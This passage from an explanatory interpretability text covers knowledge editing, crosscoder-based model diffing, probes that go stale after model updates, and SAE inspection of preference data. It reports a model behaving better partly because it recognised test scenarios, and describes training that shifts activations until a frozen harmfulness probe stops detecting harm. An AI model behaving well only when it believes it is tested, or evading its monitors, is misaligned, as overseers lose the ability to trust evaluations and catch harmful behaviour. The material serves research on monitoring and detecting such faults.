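Suppose a model wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. Sydney has the value (2, 0) and Canberra has (0, 2). The key for Australia is (1, 0), and the key for New South Wales, whose capital is Sydney, is (0.6, 0.8). The table compares an edit that uses $u = (1, 0)$ with one that uses $u = (1, -0.75)$.

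| Key | Before | Simple edit, $u = (1, 0)$ | Protective edit, $u = (1, -0.75)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| New South Wales (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 0) | (0.8, 1.2) | (2, 0) |
| Something else (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2.5, −1.5) |

Both edits correct the model's answer for the capital of Australia. The simple edit also makes the model favour Canberra as the capital of New South Wales. The protective edit avoids this but changes the value for a third key.

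Editing methods used in practice choose $u$ more carefully. ROME, from 2022, minimises the average disturbance to keys collected from ordinary text. AlphaEdit, from 2025, restricts the edit to directions that a sample of existing knowledge hardly uses. This is feasible because the layers have thousands of dimensions, but each independent key that an edit must protect removes one, so an engineer who wants to keep many edits has less and less room for new ones. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues found that models edited with ROME or its successor MEMIT at first gradually forgot earlier edits and lost other abilities, then deteriorated abruptly.

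An edit can also fail to update facts that follow logically from the one it changed. For example, the model might still say after the edit that the Australian parliament meets in Sydney. Cohen and colleagues tested editing methods for this problem in 2023 and found that they often failed to update the implied facts.

Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that causal tracing hardly helped to predict which layer would be best to edit, though the choice of layer mattered a lot. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the corrupt run has a disturbed representation of the subject. Researchers use it to find where a model stores a fact, which is where one would expect an edit to work best.

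A successful edit doesn't prove that the engineer found where the fact was stored. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what another contributed. Barez and colleagues also point out that a model may hold the same information in several places. An engineer should therefore test several layers before settling on one.

### One dictionary for two versions

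Wang and colleagues knew what had gone wrong before they compared the two versions of the model. More often, a team has updated a model and wants to know what else changed. Searching for such changes is called model diffing. An SAE trained on the old version may have no latent for something that appears only in the new one.

A crosscoder, which Bayazit and colleagues used to follow features through training, avoids this by learning one dictionary for both versions. Each entry has a single activation $f_j$ but a separate direction for each version:

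$$\hat{h}^{\text{old}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{new}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{new}}$$

(Each sum also includes a constant.) If an entry helps to reconstruct only the new version, its old direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers measure this with

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{new}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{old}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{new}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{old}}\|\right)}\right)$$

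which is 0 for an entry found only in the old version, 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both, and 1 for one found only in the new version.

### Old features that looked new

Early crosscoders appeared to find many entirely new features in fine-tuned models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that most of these were not new. They compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with its chat version, and traced the mistake to the sparsity penalty, which for each entry was

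$$\lambda f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{old}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{new}}\|\right)$$

This penalty can erase a feature from the version where it is weaker. Suppose a feature contributes 0.5 to the old version's activations and 1 to the new version's, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the crosscoder reconstructs a contribution $c$ as $a$, the loss is $(c - a)^2 + a$, which is lowest when $a$ is $c - 0.5$. The new version's contribution therefore shrinks to 0.5 and the old version's to zero. $\Delta_j$ rises from its true value of 0.75 to 1, and the feature looks completely new. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

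The penalty can also split one feature in two, a problem called latent decoupling. Suppose a refusal feature has a strength of 3 in both versions. A single shared entry with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two entries, one for each version, have a total penalty of 3 + 3 = 6. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared entry, and an engineer may wrongly conclude that fine-tuning removed one refusal feature and added another.

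To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly new feature and calculate how much of it would best reproduce the old version's activations. They then divide this amount by the corresponding amount for the new version. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.5, which correctly shows that the old version had the feature at half strength.

They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which applies a TopK SAE's limit on active features to a whole batch of text. BatchTopK does not directly push on the lengths of the directions, and a split feature now wastes one of the limited places. Most of the features this version labelled as new passed the test.

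To test whether these features mattered, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They concentrated on the start of each answer, where the two models differ most. The half of the features with the highest $\Delta_j$ closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first nine tokens they measured, while the other half closed 6%. With the old penalty, $\Delta_j$ did not identify the features that mattered.

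Over complete answers, the part of the chat model's activations that the corrected crosscoder failed to reconstruct still accounted for at least as much of the difference as the part it captured. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that now responds to different text. An existing feature can also look new if fine-tuning rotates its direction, so Barez and colleagues advise treating every supposedly new feature as a hypothesis.

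Brief fine-tuning raises a further difficulty, because the changes may be too small for a crosscoder to bother with. Most of its limited activations go to common features that both versions share, since these do most to improve the reconstruction. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a loss for failing to predict them:

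$$L_\Delta = \left\| \left(h^{\text{new}} - h^{\text{old}}\right) - \sum_{j \,\notin\, \text{shared}} f_j\left(d_j^{\text{new}} - d_j^{\text{old}}\right) \right\|^2$$

They tried this on ten models with 1 to 9 billion weights, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief or emergent misalignment. Steering with the features it found changed the planted behaviour, and in one misaligned model the strongest feature was again a toxic persona. The new crosscoder did better than methods based on SAEs but only matched simpler methods that use no dictionary, such as reading the difference between the two models' activations directly.

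Replacing a model with one of a different design is harder, because the activations may not have the same number of dimensions. Crosscoders can handle this, but *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends them only as a first step before rigorous validation with other methods.

### What reading the answers can find

An engineer could also compare two versions by reading their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. In the first, a language model lists the differences between pairs of answers to 1,000 real user prompts, then groups and summarises them. The second passes the same answers through a third model with an SAE and finds which features are more active for one version. Neither method looks inside the models under comparison, so this tests whether an SAE helps with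 reading text.

Kempf and colleagues tried both methods on three pairs of models.

| Change | Plain language model | SAE-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on risky financial advice | Found harmful advice, invented facts and much shorter answers | Found harmful advice and a taste for aggressive growth strategies |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman | Missed the assumption, but found invented facts and shorter, poorer answers | Missed the assumption, but found shorter, poorer answers |
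| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview versions | Found more tables | Found more tables and more mathematical notation |

The two methods were about equally accurate on 500 new prompts, but the language model's descriptions were usually easier to use. For example, the language model reported that the new Gemini version organised information in tables, while the SAE-based method reported an increase in vertical bars and hyphens. An engineer who only wants to know how a model's visible behaviour has changed may not need an SAE.

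Both methods missed the assumption about women because it rarely affected the answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it. That fits with what Wang and colleagues found when only 5% of the training data was bad and the answers still looked normal.

Rare faults are also easy to miss by sampling. The description of harmful advice in Qwen applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, although it identified the right model every time. A fault with that frequency has a 22% chance of not appearing in 44 random answers. Wang and colleagues could separate their aligned and misaligned models by feature activations on a single prompt, which takes very little compute once the SAE exists. But a team first has to train an SAE with millions of features and find the right feature, whereas it can start collecting answers immediately. For a single small update, reading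 answers is probably the better choice. The SAE becomes easier to justify if the team can reuse it for many updates.

Anthropic also used inspection to check a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it in 2025. Its researchers compared the model's features from early and late in its final training. Features for recognising artificial test scenarios had grown stronger, and suppressing them made the model misbehave somewhat more often in tests. This suggested that the model had behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests.

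### When a probe goes out of date

A probe can become unreliable when the model it reads changes. The probe for overheated bearings, which added two activations and subtracted 3, gave overheated bearings a score of 1 and normal ones a score of −1. If an update lowers both activations by 1, the scores become −1 and −3, and the alarm never sounds. An engineer can repair the probe by making it subtract 1 instead of 3, because overheated bearings still score higher than normal ones.

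If an update instead moves overheated bearings to (3, −1) and leaves normal ones at (1, 1), both get a score of −1, so no threshold can separate them and she has to train a new probe. A probe that subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 would work, and its direction is perpendicular to the old probe's.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a severe test, in which the probe's own score drove the update. The researchers trained language models to produce activations that a probe for harmful answers would score as harmless. One of the models, Mistral 7B, had no moderation mechanism, and the other was a version of Llama 3 8B from which someone had removed the tendency to refuse. The probe started from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, and the researchers handled it in three ways:

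- They kept it frozen throughout.
- They updated it after every training step, starting from its current weights.
- They discarded it after every step and trained a new one.

The frozen probe failed in the same way as the bearing probe after the first update. All the activations shifted until harmful answers were on the harmless side of the boundary. The probe's training loss fell to zero while the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Updated and retrained probes kept up with the models, whose answers became much less harmful. By the end, these probes' directions had turned by up to about 90 degrees.

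The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the finished models and measured their AUC, the chance that a random harmful answer scores higher than a random harmless one. After training with single linear probes, the AUC was between 0.87 and 0.90, even in the frozen-probe runs, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. Harmfulness was therefore still easy to read with a new probe, although the old one had stopped working. An engineer can refit the probe without new labels by running the same labelled answers through the new model.

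A refitted probe can still perform poorly if the examples it was fitted to don't resemble the cases it is later used on. The researchers also trained a third model, Qwen3-14B, to be more honest. Before this training, a probe for dishonesty had an AUC of 0.99 on answers like those it was fitted to, but only 0.73 on a different honesty test.

Training against the probe had side effects too. The models hardly ever refused harmful requests outright. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers were garbled. Someone had to read the answers to find these problems, because the harmfulness score had improved.

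### Probes after ordinary training

Most updates don't try to change what a probe reads. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, included some ordinary training in their experiments with Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion weights. They fine-tuned it on toxic comments, with and without a penalty from a probe. They also tried preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, using either a text classifier or probes to pick the less toxic one. Afterwards they tested old probes that they had not used in training, as well as new probes trained on the updated model.

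| Training | Toxic answers afterwards | AUC of old probes | AUC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| The same, with a penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Preference training with a text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference training with one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference training with ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

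After ordinary fine-tuning, the old probes still ranked answers very well, and retraining them made almost no difference. This ranking was measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so an engineer would still need to check that the alarm goes off at the right point.

Preference training with a text classifier was the exception. It reduced toxicity most, but the old probes became less accurate and the retrained ones were even worse. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing answers with a probe encourages the model to keep toxicity readable, while choosing them with a text classifier doesn't. The result may also be partly due to chance, because they ran each experiment with only one seed and describe the results as noisy. Still, an engineer should compare the old and new probes on the same fresh examples before discarding the old one.

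A change in a probe's direction alone is little cause for concern. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes for one unchanged model, each on a different sample of comments, and the probes' directions were about 75 degrees apart on average. Many different directions can evidently detect the same property.

### Checking the data before the update

Inspection can also help a team prevent a fault. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use SAE features to examine preference training data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. They look for features that are significantly more common in the preferred answers. These suggest what a model might learn from the data, including things nobody meant to teach it. For example, they found that training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

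Once a team has found an unwanted concept, it can remove the incentive to learn it. In the standard theory of preference training, the probability of an answer $y$ changes from $\pi_0(y)$ to

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ limits how far the model can move. Suppose a plain answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, with rewards of 2 and 3. With $\beta = 1$, the flattering answer becomes $e^{3-2} \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the plain one. If a flattery feature scores the answers 0 and 1, subtracting this score from the reward makes them equally likely again. But if the feature also responds to ordinary politeness, the model will learn to be less polite.

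Bhalla and colleagues compared this correction with three alternatives. The first removes the parts of the data that express the concept. The second steers the model towards the concept during training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. The third asks for the concept, such as flattery, in the training prompts and omits the request later, so that the model learns to express it only when asked.

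To test these methods, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote answers to 5% of the prompts used to train Llama 3.1 8B so that they showed a trait such as overconfidence or excessive formality. This was enough for the model to pick up the trait. The four methods usually reduced it substantially, although removing individual tokens worked less reliably for traits that affect a whole answer. Because the researchers planted the traits themselves, the experiment tested how well a team can suppress a known trait, not whether it would have noticed the trait in the data.
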